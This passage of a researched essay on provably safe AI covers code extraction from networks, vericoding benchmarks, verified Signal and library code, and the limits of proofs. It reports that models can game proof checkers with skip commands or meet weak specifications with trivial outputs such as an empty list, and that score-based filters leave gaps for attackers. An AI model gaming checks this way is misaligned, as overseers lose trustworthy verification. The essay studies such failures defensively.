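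The theory also gives a rough idea of how much a shorter program could do, but the answer depends heavily on the exponent. Michaud and colleagues estimated the exponent a second way, from 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. They grouped tokens for which training would nudge the model's weights in similar directions, assuming that such predictions use the same part of the network. Many groups made sense, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with 1.08 from the loss. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and regarded the two figures as compatible.

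For the length of a program, the difference is enormous. If the list of skills never ends and each prediction needs exactly one of them, the formula gives these figures:

| Skills in the program | Predictions covered, exponent 1.08 | Predictions covered, exponent 1.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 46% | 83% |
| 1 million | 70% | 97% |
| 1 billion | 83% | 99% |
| **Skills needed to cover 90%** | **630 billion** | **8,400** |

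At ten lines per skill, a program with 8,400 skills would have 84,000 lines, an ordinary size for commercial software. The other estimate would require more skills than Llama 3.1 has weights. If the theory is right, the larger estimate is probably closer to the truth, because it is based on how real models improved as they grew. The smaller one is based on the groups, which came from a very small model and only from predictions it already made well.

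The plan could still work if the program were long, because machines can check long proofs. If the skills were separate, an AI could write and verify the code for each one individually. Michaud and colleagues suggested that understanding a network would then mean listing its quanta, and that people might translate these into something like code and run it in place of the network.

Whether a program can match a network depends largely on how many of the network's skills are algorithms and how many are facts. Code can reduce an algorithm such as addition to one line, but the name of a country's capital takes up about as much room in a program as anywhere else. Both are quanta in the theory, which doesn't estimate how many there are of each. Tegmark's suggestion to move a model's facts into a database and prove things only about its algorithms depends on this split between facts and algorithms.

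### Later tests of the theory

Some later evidence supports the idea that smooth progress hides sudden steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study that split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs hidden by the average. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory to make predictions about models that read the same text repeatedly. More passes over the text do not add new rare skills, so the number of skills depends on both the model's size and the amount of different text.

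The claim that skills are separate has held up less well. Michaud and colleagues themselves found that, for most tokens, predictions improved at several model sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute to predicting each token. They said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. According to *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), networks probably learn skills gradually and in parallel. A trained network would then contain many partly learned skills, and it is unclear what code for a partly learned skill should look like.

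*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) raises two problems that matter more for extraction. The quanta that researchers find often don't correspond to skills a person can interpret, and the theory doesn't account for how skills build on one another. If translating a sentence uses hundreds of smaller skills in combination, a proof about each skill would establish little about the translation.

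*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which Michaud co-wrote, reports that the power-law theory accurately predicts the effect of a model's size but usually underestimates the benefit of longer training. A "domino" model, in which learning one skill sets off the next, seems to fit published results on the effect of longer training better, though it also fails in some cases.

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) cites experiments in which the loss followed a power law even though the data, such as random walks on a network of points, had no obvious power-law structure. A smoothly falling loss is therefore weak evidence about how often a model needs each skill. This undermines the estimate of 630 billion skills, which relies on that inference, but it doesn't show that a short program exists.

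### Discoveries that AI systems write down as code

The best evidence for Tegmark's view comes from AI systems that find new algorithms and write them down. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, starts from a simple program that solves a problem badly. A language model changes the program, separate software scores each new version, and the better versions become starting points for further changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection.

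Tegmark and Omohundro considered a direct search through Python programs close to hopeless. AlphaEvolve searches through programs, but it uses a language model to propose changes that a programmer might try. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists AlphaEvolve's uses in scheduling work in data centres, designing circuits and speeding up matrix multiplication, the calculation that neural networks perform most.

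People still describe the problem, write the first program and usually supply the scoring software. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

By November 2026, people had to do much less. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, solves a problem that had been open for decades. If we know the cost of laying a cable between various pairs of towns, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that connects all the towns. An algorithm runs in linear time if doubling the number of possible cables only doubles the work.

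In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains that one earlier algorithm ran in linear time but relied on random choices. The best one without randomness took slightly longer than linear time, by a slowly growing factor that stays below five for any network anyone could build. The new algorithm removes that factor, which matters much more in theory than in practice. Khanna, Putterman and Song credited the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked the work, then simplified and clarified it.

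GPT-6.2 Astra's spanning tree algorithm was new, whereas MIPS had extracted only algorithms that people already knew. It therefore answers the doubt that AI might discover methods it couldn't put into a form people can check. Tegmark had imagined Bengio doing roughly the same thing for rockets.

In both cases, though, the AI wrote the algorithm and nobody examined its weights, so this is Tegmark and Omohundro's first route, not extraction. The model also may not have had the algorithm stored in its weights. It ran on settings that allow a lot of computation, and it probably worked the idea out along the way. Writing down a new discovery is different from writing down an ability that one already uses without knowing how. People can explain a proof they have just found, but they can't explain how they recognise a friend's face in enough detail for anyone to program it.

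Addition was easy because success could be defined precisely, and the same is true of these tasks. A spanning tree has an exact definition, and AlphaEvolve needs a score that a computer can calculate. These results greatly extend the range of tasks for which AI can supply a short program, but they provide little evidence about tasks such as conversation, where nobody knows whether a short program exists.

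### Measuring the extractable share

Tegmark's conjecture is that the share of a network's knowledge that can be turned into code grows with its intelligence. To test it, someone would first have to define the share. One possibility is to ask an AI to write a program for a task it does well, or to extract one from its weights, and then compare scores:

```
share = (program's score − baseline) / (network's score − baseline)
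```

The baseline is the accuracy of guessing. For example, if a network sorts 80% of photographs correctly into a thousand categories, guessing gets 0.1% right and the program gets 20% right, the program achieves about 25% of the network's improvement over guessing.

The program would need a strict limit on its length, including any stored numbers. Otherwise, a program could copy the network's weights and always score 100%. The tasks should also be ones for which nobody has published a competitive program, because a model could write out a textbook sorting algorithm from its training data without extracting anything from the network. To test the conjecture, researchers would then have to repeat the measurement on models of increasing ability, with the same tasks and length limit.

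Nobody appears to have tested Tegmark's conjecture, and his only support for it is the comparison between cats and people. The interpretability benchmark that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023 would help compare extraction tools, but every network in it would learn from data produced by a known algorithm, so each would have a short program by design. The 62 tasks for MIPS have the same limitation, so its success on 32 of them does not show that about half of what networks learn can be turned into code. Hayes and colleagues came closer by using ordinary language models, but they measured only attention patterns and did not check whether the results changed with the models' ability.

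Any measured share of a network's knowledge that can be turned into code would be only a minimum, since a better tool might extract more. This makes the conjecture hard to refute, because a low score for one model could mean either that its knowledge doesn't fit into code or that nobody has yet found the right way to extract it.

Progress in AI-written code doesn't settle the matter either. Newer models can write down far more than older ones, but they also know more, and the conjecture is about the fraction of their knowledge they can write down. The quantization theory gives a reason to expect that fraction to fall. If larger networks mainly add rarer skills, and rare skills are more often isolated facts and special cases than general rules, each addition would be harder to shorten than the last. Greater intelligence might outweigh this by helping a model find rules where people see only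 special cases, as GPT-6.2 Astra did when it found a simpler limit on the work a spanning tree requires.

A rise in the share of their ability that models can export also wouldn't be enough for the plan to succeed. If that share rose from 5% to 50%, the conjecture would be true, but a company that deployed only the exported programs would still offer a much worse chatbot than a competitor that deployed the network.

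## AI that writes software together with its proof

In its later work on verified code, the MIT group takes the more direct route from the 2023 paper, having a language model write the program itself rather than extracting it from a neural network. The two lines of work overlapped. DafnyBench, the group's benchmark for AI-written proofs, appeared in June 2024, four months after the first version of the MIPS paper.

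Bursuc and colleagues use "vericoding" to mean starting from a formal specification and accepting only code that comes with a valid proof. They contrast it with "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program in ordinary language and accepts whatever code the model returns. They suggest that future compilers, which turn source code into something a machine can run, could include a proof as their last step, and that people might one day write only specifications.

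### The vericoding loop

One of the tasks in the benchmark is binary addition, which the group had already extracted from a recurrent network. In simplified notation, the specification looks like this:

```
value(empty list) = 0
value(x followed by rest) = x + 2 × value(rest)

add(v, w) = ?

To prove: if v and w contain only 0s and 1s, so does add(v, w), and
          value(add(v, w)) = value(v) + value(w)
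```

The first two lines define the number that a list of bits represents, lowest bit first, so 1, 1, 0 represents 3. The question mark shows where the program should go, and the proof is missing too. The lists can be any length, so a solution has to work for numbers of any size, whereas the proof for the extracted adder covered only ten bits.

The rest is automatic:

1. The model receives a file with the specification and the holes.
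2. It returns text for each hole, which includes the program, the proof and any helper functions.
3. A script looks for known ways of cheating and inserts the text into the original file.
4. The proof checker for Dafny, Verus or Lean runs on the completed file.
5. If the script or the checker rejects it, the model gets the error messages and tries again.

Each model had five attempts per task, or ten for the arithmetic on large numbers, and could rewrite the program between attempts to make the proof easier. The specification for addition has no speed requirement, so a slow program with a simple proof counts as much as a fast one.

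Step 3 is necessary because the checker can accept an incomplete proof. Proof languages have commands for skipping unfinished parts, and a model could use one to get an empty proof accepted. The script rejects such shortcuts, including some that Bursuc and colleagues noticed only during their experiments. The model also can't replace the specification with an easier one, because its text goes only into the holes.

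### What the 2025 benchmark measured

The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 remained after quality checks. They came from programming exercises, the documentation of the NumPy mathematics library and earlier verification benchmarks, except for 62 tasks on large-number arithmetic that the researchers wrote. Language models translated many specifications from one programming language into another. Most tasks ask for a single function, and the solutions are typically shorter than 100 lines.

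The published headline figures are 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean. They count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model did considerably worse in each language:

| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

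Pooling the models' results is a reasonable strategy for this kind of work because a proof checker can identify a correct solution without anyone having to judge the attempts. Someone who wants a verified program can run all nine models and keep whatever passes. This takes up to 45 attempts instead of five, though, so the pooled figure doesn't measure what one model can do.

The Lean figures leave out another 4,006 tasks whose specifications were weak enough to allow more trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38.0% of those.

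Bursuc and colleagues suggest some likely reasons for the gaps between languages. Dafny treats whole numbers as unlimited, while a Verus proof also has to show that a calculation never exceeds the largest number the machine can store. Verus is also newer, so the models' training data contains less of it. For Lean, they suspect that the models' training in the language was mainly on mathematics. A person writing a Lean proof also sees what remains to be proved after every line, whereas these models received that information only after each complete attempt.

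The models could usually write a program but had trouble with the proof. Longer solutions failed more often, while the length of the specification made little difference. On one set of tasks, the researchers also gave the models a description in English, but the results were slightly worse on average.

DafnyBench tests an easier skill. The model receives a finished program and its specification, and has to supply only the intermediate claims Dafny needs, like the claim about k steps in the sorting proof. In June 2024, the best model, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded on 68% of the benchmark's 782 programs. Bursuc and colleagues report a rise to 96% in just over a year, and Tegmark cited the same figure in his November 2025 talk.

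However, the 68% is for a single model and the 96% is for a pool of models. The best single model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 89%. Between single models, the failure rate therefore fell from 32% to 11%, which is fast progress even without the pooled figure.

The researchers also read some of the solutions that had passed, choosing five at random for each combination of language and source. In roughly 9% of them, the specification was too weak to capture what its original author had meant. In about another 15%, a model had translated the specification badly from another language. A proof guarantees only that the code meets its specification, so in almost a quarter of the sample the checker had accepted a valid proof of something other than the intended claim.

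These percentages are rough because the sample had at most about 125 solutions. The reviewers found many weak specifications in Verus, some in Lean, and almost no problems in the Dafny solutions, so the high Dafny score is probably the most trustworthy of the three.

### Scores in 2026

In November 2025, Tegmark predicted that vericoding would soon get much better, and it did. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, retested Lean, which had been the hardest language. Yao kept 423 tasks from the three sources with the most reliable specifications and left out those that models had written from informal descriptions.

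With the 2025 loop and without reasoning before answering, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of the tasks, slightly more than the 22.5% GPT-5 had solved. Yao then let the model reason before each answer, keep the whole conversation in view instead of starting over after each failure, and search Mathlib, Lean's large library of existing theorems. Each reply from the model counted as one call, whether it contained a search or a solution.

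| Set-up for GPT-5.4 | All 423 tasks | The 62 large-number tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 loop, five attempts | 24.6% | 9.7% |
| New loop, 10 calls | 60.3% | 19.4% |
| New loop, 20 calls | 79.7% | 32.3% |
| New loop, 30 calls | 89.6% | 67.7% |
| New loop, 50 calls | 95.0% | 87.1% |

In the ten-call run, GPT-5.4 spent most of its calls searching for theorems and submitted fewer than four solutions per task on average, so the improvement didn't come from extra attempts. The run cost about 15 cents per task at list prices, before the discount for rereading earlier parts of the conversation.

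GPT-5.4 solved only 20 of the large-number tasks in its first 20 calls and then another 22 in the next ten. Yao suggests that the model may stick with its first idea for a long time before trying a better one. To counter this, Yao had one copy of the model propose several strategies and other copies try them. The first version of this method solved 67.8% of all tasks with 50 calls, compared with 95.0% when one copy kept going. A later version solved more of the medium-difficulty tasks for the same amount of text, but the single copy still did better on the hardest ones.

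Yao concludes that the strongest models have little room left to improve on this benchmark. Cheaper models still do, since with the same 50 calls GPT-5.4-mini solved 57.0% and Google's Gemini 3 Flash 38.1%. A language model had also translated two of the three sources into Lean, so the audit's warning may apply to some of these successes.

The tasks were still short, but AI systems have since written very long proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how, in September, Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude worked for 11 days, largely without help, and wrote 13 million lines of Lean with 29,500 intermediate theorems.

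Software proofs have also become quicker. According to slides from the Lean FRO (2026), a project to verify the Move programming language's borrow checker, which prevents programs from misusing memory, took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it.

### Signal Shot

Signal is a messaging app that encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. More than 100 million people rely on it, according to *Lean*, a talk by the language's creator (de Moura, 2026). Signal Shot, which began in April 2026, is a public attempt to verify Signal's protocol and the Rust code that implements it. BAIF runs it with Signal and the Lean FRO. The verification company Runtime Verification says in *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* that BAIF's programme funds the work.

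A messaging app can be insecure in two ways. The protocol, meaning the rules by which two phones agree on secret keys and keep replacing them, may have a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Or the protocol may be sound while the code contains a mistake. Tegmark's slides divide the project accordingly:

1. One group of researchers proves that the protocols, described abstractly, are secure against a defined attacker. At the same time, others prove that individual Rust functions meet their specifications.
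2. They connect the two sets of results, to show that the code really carries out the protocols.
3. They extend the proofs to whole sessions between users and to several protocols working together.

Others had already done parts of this. The verification company Cryspen helped Signal's engineers build a formal model of SPQR, a newer part of the protocol meant to withstand quantum computers. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* explains that the engineers could then maintain the model themselves and test whether a design change broke a security property. The software repeats these checks automatically as the code changes, but the checks cover only the model of the protocol, which is half of the problem.

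The Beneficial AI Foundation started its work on code with curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for the arithmetic behind Signal's keys. The foundation's *Formally Verifying* describes a version with specifications and proofs written in Verus next to the original code. Other software that depends on the library, such as the anonymity network Tor, could benefit from the same proofs.

BAIF has also been verifying the library in Lean, using the same method as Signal Shot. A tool called Aeneas translates each Rust function into Lean, someone writes a theorem stating what the function should do, and a person or an AI proves it.

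One example on Tegmark's slides is a function that tidies up how a large number is stored. The library does arithmetic modulo p = 2^255 − 19, so numbers wrap around at p as hours do on a clock. These numbers are too long for a 64-bit processor to handle in one piece, so the library stores each in five 64-bit parts. After a few additions, a part may hold more than it should, so the function carries the excess to the next part, as in ordinary addition. It multiplies any excess from the highest part by 19 and adds it to the lowest, because 2^255 equals 19 modulo p.

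The theorem has three clauses. The result must be at the same position on the clock face as the input, each of its five parts must be below a fixed limit, and the number they form must also be below a fixed limit. The theorem puts no conditions on the input, so it covers all 2^320 combinations of five 64-bit values. The programmers wrote the function for speed, and its correctness is hard to see from the code. A random test could easily miss an error that occurs only when one part is close to its maximum value.

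People write these specifications, and coding agents can write the proofs. People still read the finished proofs to make sure that others can understand and maintain them and that they don't take too long to check.

People also have to trust the translation, because if Aeneas mistranslates a function, the proof is about a slightly different program. The tool's growing use should help expose such errors. Microsoft uses it to verify new parts of SymCrypt, the cryptographic code in Windows and the Azure cloud service (Microsoft, *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*). Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, used Aeneas or a similar tool on cryptographic code for the Ethereum Foundation. Two commercial AI provers completed the proofs, and Lean checked every one.

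In a project with many contributors, it is easy to lose track of what remains unproved. BAIF's VeriLib website shows which functions call which others, which have specifications, and which proofs are complete. It also lists every statement that a proof assumes without proving. The website is meant to make it visible when a function's finished proof depends on an unfinished one.

At the launch, much of libsignal, the library that contains Signal's protocol code, still lacked specifications and proofs, and the slides included a call for volunteers to write them. In *Software Verification in Lean* (2026), Cryspen promised its tools and expertise.

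### The machine-code proofs for Signal

The most complete results on Signal so far came out on 10 November 2026. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, used a team of AI agents to prove key security properties of libsignal. Their co-author Sam Schlesinger is also listed among the collaborators on the Signal Shot slides.

The proofs cover the handshake, in which two phones first agree on a key, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys during a conversation. They establish four properties:

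- Handshake secrecy means that an attacker can't learn the key from the first exchange.
- Authentication means that each phone is really communicating with the one it expects.
- Forward secrecy means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages.
- Post-compromise security means that a conversation becomes secure again some time after a theft, once the phones have exchanged new keys.

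Chaudhuri and colleagues skipped the translation from Rust and worked directly on the machine code, the instructions that the phone's processor carries out. This means nobody has to trust Aeneas or the compiler that turned the Rust into machine code. But the approach required a mathematical description of how the processor behaves, and a mistake in that description could invalidate the result.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. People have to trust about 26,000 of them, which describe the processor and give the specifications. That is 0.4% of the total, but still as long as a few novels. Humans guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while the prover agents worked on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean had checked it against the approved specification.

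According to the paper, these are the first proofs to connect the security of a protocol with the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Making that connection was the second stage of Signal Shot, which had started less than seven months earlier. The remaining stages go further. A proof about Rust source code may be easier for Signal's programmers to keep up to date than one about machine code, which changes every time they compile a new version.

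### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

Signal's engineers helped design a project around their own software. Most programmers will never write a formal specification, and in October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published a way around this that uses existing tests.

A fuzz test is a small program that feeds random data to a piece of software to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests continuously on open-source libraries. Passing a fuzz test normally means that nobody has yet found an input that causes a crash. Claude had to prove that no such input exists, so the test itself became the specification.

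Claude produced no-crash proofs for 239 fuzz tests from 123 libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each compiled test program will finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The proofs cover only programs that do one thing at a time and are compiled for a RISC-V processor, and they assume a simplified model of that processor and the Linux operating system.

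Memory errors are a good target for this method. They occur when a program reads or writes outside the memory it is supposed to use, and attackers can sometimes exploit them to take over a computer. They are also easy to define without knowing what the software is for, so the same definition works for a library that reads images and one that reads web pages.

Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs came to about 180 million lines. They are written in Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian news site OpenNET. It gives the example of a program with 18,000 machine instructions that needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction. Most of the lines will go unread, but people don't need to read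 them as long as Rocq accepts the proofs.

Trying to prove that a program can't crash is also a good way to find bugs, because any attempt to prove a false claim fails, usually near the mistake. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and wrote fixes for them. One was a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. For some of the libraries, the final proof therefore applies to a repaired version.

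Verifying software by traditional methods was very slow. The operating system kernel seL4, whose developers finished the first proof in 2009, took 20 person-years to verify, according to Anthropic. The blog post *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the proof of CompCert, a C compiler, at about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. The proof for Anthropic's 18,000-instruction example is 14 times as long as CompCert's, so length is a poor guide to how hard a proof was or how much it establishes.

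The seL4 and CompCert proofs also establish much more than the absence of crashes. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, and CompCert's shows that the machine code it produces behaves like the original C program. A library with one of Anthropic's proofs could still give wrong answers, as long as it didn't crash. The comparison with 20 person-years therefore overstates how much less work a full correctness proof now takes.

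Anthropic and Theorem also tried to prove more ambitious properties of a few programs. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard for its data format. Claude also wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language, and the team applied Verus to it. The interpreter is another example of vericoding, and is much longer than the functions in the 2025 benchmark.

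### Ordinary software

All of these projects verify ordinary software, not neural networks. Signal's code, libexpat and a function that adds two lists of bits consist of instructions with exact meanings, which a proof can follow one by one. Claude and GPT-5.4 wrote many of the proofs, but their own weights remain unreadable. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who co-wrote Anthropic's report, led the 2024 work on compact proofs about tiny transformers, which gave guarantees for a network with 8,320 weights. The newer guarantees cover software that millions of people use.

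The results strongly support one part of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, the idea that an untrusted AI could write the proofs as long as a checker examined them. Writing the code and finding the proof were the two hard steps in 2023, and they have become much easier.

The other two steps have changed less. People still write or approve most specifications, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that this step, together with choosing the right model of the software, is now the bottleneck. The benchmark tasks rarely require the other step, discovering new algorithms.

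Vericoding can begin only once someone has a specification of what the program must do. For a spam filter, Claude could probably write a verified program that reads any email without crashing and never deletes a message. To replace the neural network that recognises spam, it would also have to write down what the network has learned about spam, which is the subject of Tegmark's conjecture about extractable knowledge.

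## What a proof leaves out

A proof can be correct and still leave people at risk. The specification may be wrong, the verified program may rely on unverified code, or the hardware may not behave as the proof assumes. AI that is better at finding proofs doesn't fix these problems by itself, because they lie outside the statement it is proving.

### Valid proofs of the wrong specification

If a sorting specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The proof takes a line or two, and the checker correctly accepts it.

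Bursuc and colleagues describe a vericoding task that was supposed to produce a sorted list without repeats. The specification was too weak, and a language model met it by returning the empty list.

Experts can miss such gaps too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The specification also needed to require that every shared element appear in the result. An automated check caught this mistake and several others that the reviewers had missed.

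*Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example of a specification that was too loose about outputs and too strict about inputs. The program should swap the case of a letter and return any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a specification that required only that a lowercase letter produce some capital letter, so a program that always returns "Q" would meet it. The specification also excluded valid inputs such as "+", so a proof would not cover them. The verifier accepted both this specification and an empty one.

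Sometimes the request itself is unclear. Lahiri gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reader expects 1, 2, 3, 4 and another expects 1, 3, 4, with both 2s gone. Either version is easy to specify, but only the person who made the request knows which one is right.

### What "does not help make a weapon" would have to contain

Tegmark and Omohundro write that people who want to be sure their AGI never invents bioweapons must impose that requirement and never run a version that doesn't provably obey it. For a chatbot, the specification would have to sort every possible reply into acceptable and unacceptable. That would take at least:

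- a definition of a weapon that covers designs nobody has thought of yet;
- a measure of help, which compares what the user could do with the reply and without it, since much of the relevant biology is in textbooks;
- a prediction of what the reader will do, because the same page on growing bacteria could serve a vaccine maker or a terrorist;
- a rule for combinations, because someone could assemble a dangerous procedure from twenty harmless answers;
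- a requirement to be useful, because otherwise a chatbot that refuses every request would pass, just as the empty list does.

Tegmark and Omohundro accept much of this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which they wrote with Dalrymple and others, gives the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. A robust definition of harmful advice would need a very detailed model of the world, and people would still disagree about borderline cases. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful avoids the need for such a model, but then someone has to reliably read the beliefs of a black box.

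A developer could use a substitute for danger that is easier to measure, such as a score that a second neural network gives each reply. A short program could then withhold any reply that scores above a limit. It is easy to prove that no high-scoring reply gets out, but the proof doesn't rule out dangerous replies with low scores, which an attacker will look for. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

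### The bugs in lean-zip

Even a good specification covers only the code it is about. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes how, in early 2026, a researcher at the Lean FRO had Claude rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean. Claude wrote a readable version, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and proved theorems about it with little human guidance. The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original, at every compression level. The size limit comes from how Claude built the proof.

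A program that returned its input unchanged when compressing and decompressing would satisfy the theorem without making any file smaller, although the existing tests make it unlikely that this library does so. The theorem also covers only data produced by the library's own compressor, while an attacker can send the decompressor any data.

The blogger behind kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* tested the result, called lean-zip, in April. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified, and told the agent to attack it. The agent ran 16 fuzz testers for about 19 hours, which tried almost 106 million inputs. It found two bugs:

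- **A crash in the archive reader.** A ZIP file includes a number giving the size of its contents. The reader believed this number and asked for that much memory, so a 156-byte file that claimed to hold several exabytes made the program crash. Nobody had proved anything about this part of lean-zip.
- **A memory error in Lean's runtime.** The runtime is the supporting code that every Lean program uses while it runs. To store n bytes, it reserved 24 + n bytes. When n was the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to 23, and the program could then write far more data than the reserved space could hold.

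The second bug affected every version of Lean to date. It was in a function that any Lean program uses when it stores an array of bytes. Lean's proofs assume that the runtime is correct.

The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which is a good result because compression software has a long history of them. This is probably due in large part to the Lean language, whose rules prevent most memory errors, since the main theorem is about recovering the original data after compression.

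The software that checks proofs can also have bugs. In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean 4.33.1 accepted. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the proof exploited a function that extracts part of a text. At an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole text. Combining the two results proves that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

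The proof used an option that relies on the compiler as well as on Lean's kernel, the small core that checks each step. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's list of the proof's assumptions showed the reliance on the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, in which an untrusted AI writes the proofs, should forbid such options and use several independent checkers. The Lean FRO already compares independently written kernels to find bugs in any one of them.

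### World model, specification and verifier

A proof about a program also normally assumes that the computer's memory keeps a value until the program changes it. In the Rowhammer attack, repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighboring rows, so an attacker can change data without writing to it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware.

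Rounding causes similar trouble. Differential privacy protects people in a database by adding random noise to published statistics. Its guarantees assume exact numbers, but computers round, and according to the Lean FRO, a researcher named Mironov used the rounding to break the protection. A newer version, which Amazon's cloud service uses, is backed by more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof. People still have to trust the tool that turns the verified Lean code into the program that runs.

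*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes such assumptions explicit in its three components, and gives each a scale from weakest to strongest:

| Component | For a self-driving car | Weakest version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | How the car and the people around it may move | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | None needed, because the property holds in every possible world |
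| Specification | An upper limit on the risk of a collision | None | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Proves that the controller stays under the limit | No numerical guarantee | A proven limit, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Engineers already write world models by hand for controlled settings, such as aircraft controllers. To account for human behavior, Dalrymple and his co-authors suggest listing everything a person might do, instead of predicting what they will do, and proving the system safe in every case. This makes the proof more trustworthy but can also make it impossible. For example, if the list includes a pedestrian stepping out just in front of a car, no moving car can be proved safe.

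They also show how an imperfect model weakens a guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps. The real system is then safe with probability at least

```
(1 − ε)^n
```

For an error rate of one in a million per step and one step per second, this gives about 92% for a day and practically zero for a year. A system that acts often therefore needs an extremely accurate model or frequent renewal of its guarantee.

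Proponents of provably safe AI have two replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a written model at least makes those beliefs visible. This is a good reason to write models down, but it doesn't make them accurate. The second is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must itself have an accurate model, so such models are possible. But the AI's model may be as unreadable as the rest of its weights. A safety proof also needs a broader model than an attacker does, because it has to cover every plan rather than just one.

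### Progress on world models since 2024

One hope in 2024 was that AI would write the world models. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested this in November with five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. The language models had to turn a written description into a formal game, listing the players, the possible situations, each player's options and the chance of each outcome.

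The researchers had written reference versions of nine simple games. Of 135 attempts, 134 passed a strict check that the game ran and was consistent, but only 28 matched the reference. The average agreement was 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match. The usual mistake was adding things, as when Claude Opus 5 used four bids in a bidding game that permitted two and ended up with 101 possible situations.

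A mismatch isn't always an error, because a game can have several reasonable formalisations. The researchers also turned off the models' ability to reason before answering, so the scores probably understate what these systems can do. But the invented bids were a plain mistake that no mechanical check caught, and a proof about that version of the game would have applied to different rules.

The British agency ARIA has put the most organised effort into this problem. Its Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled plans to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models would probably soon have many of the necessary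 abilities. The leading candidate for a demonstration became a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million moved from training AI to building tools. One of these tools, a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks, was still a goal in May 2026. By then the programme had chosen cybersecurity as its first application. World models for software and computers are therefore well ahead of those for people or diseases, even in a programme that set out to build both.

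### What Gödel's theorem gives

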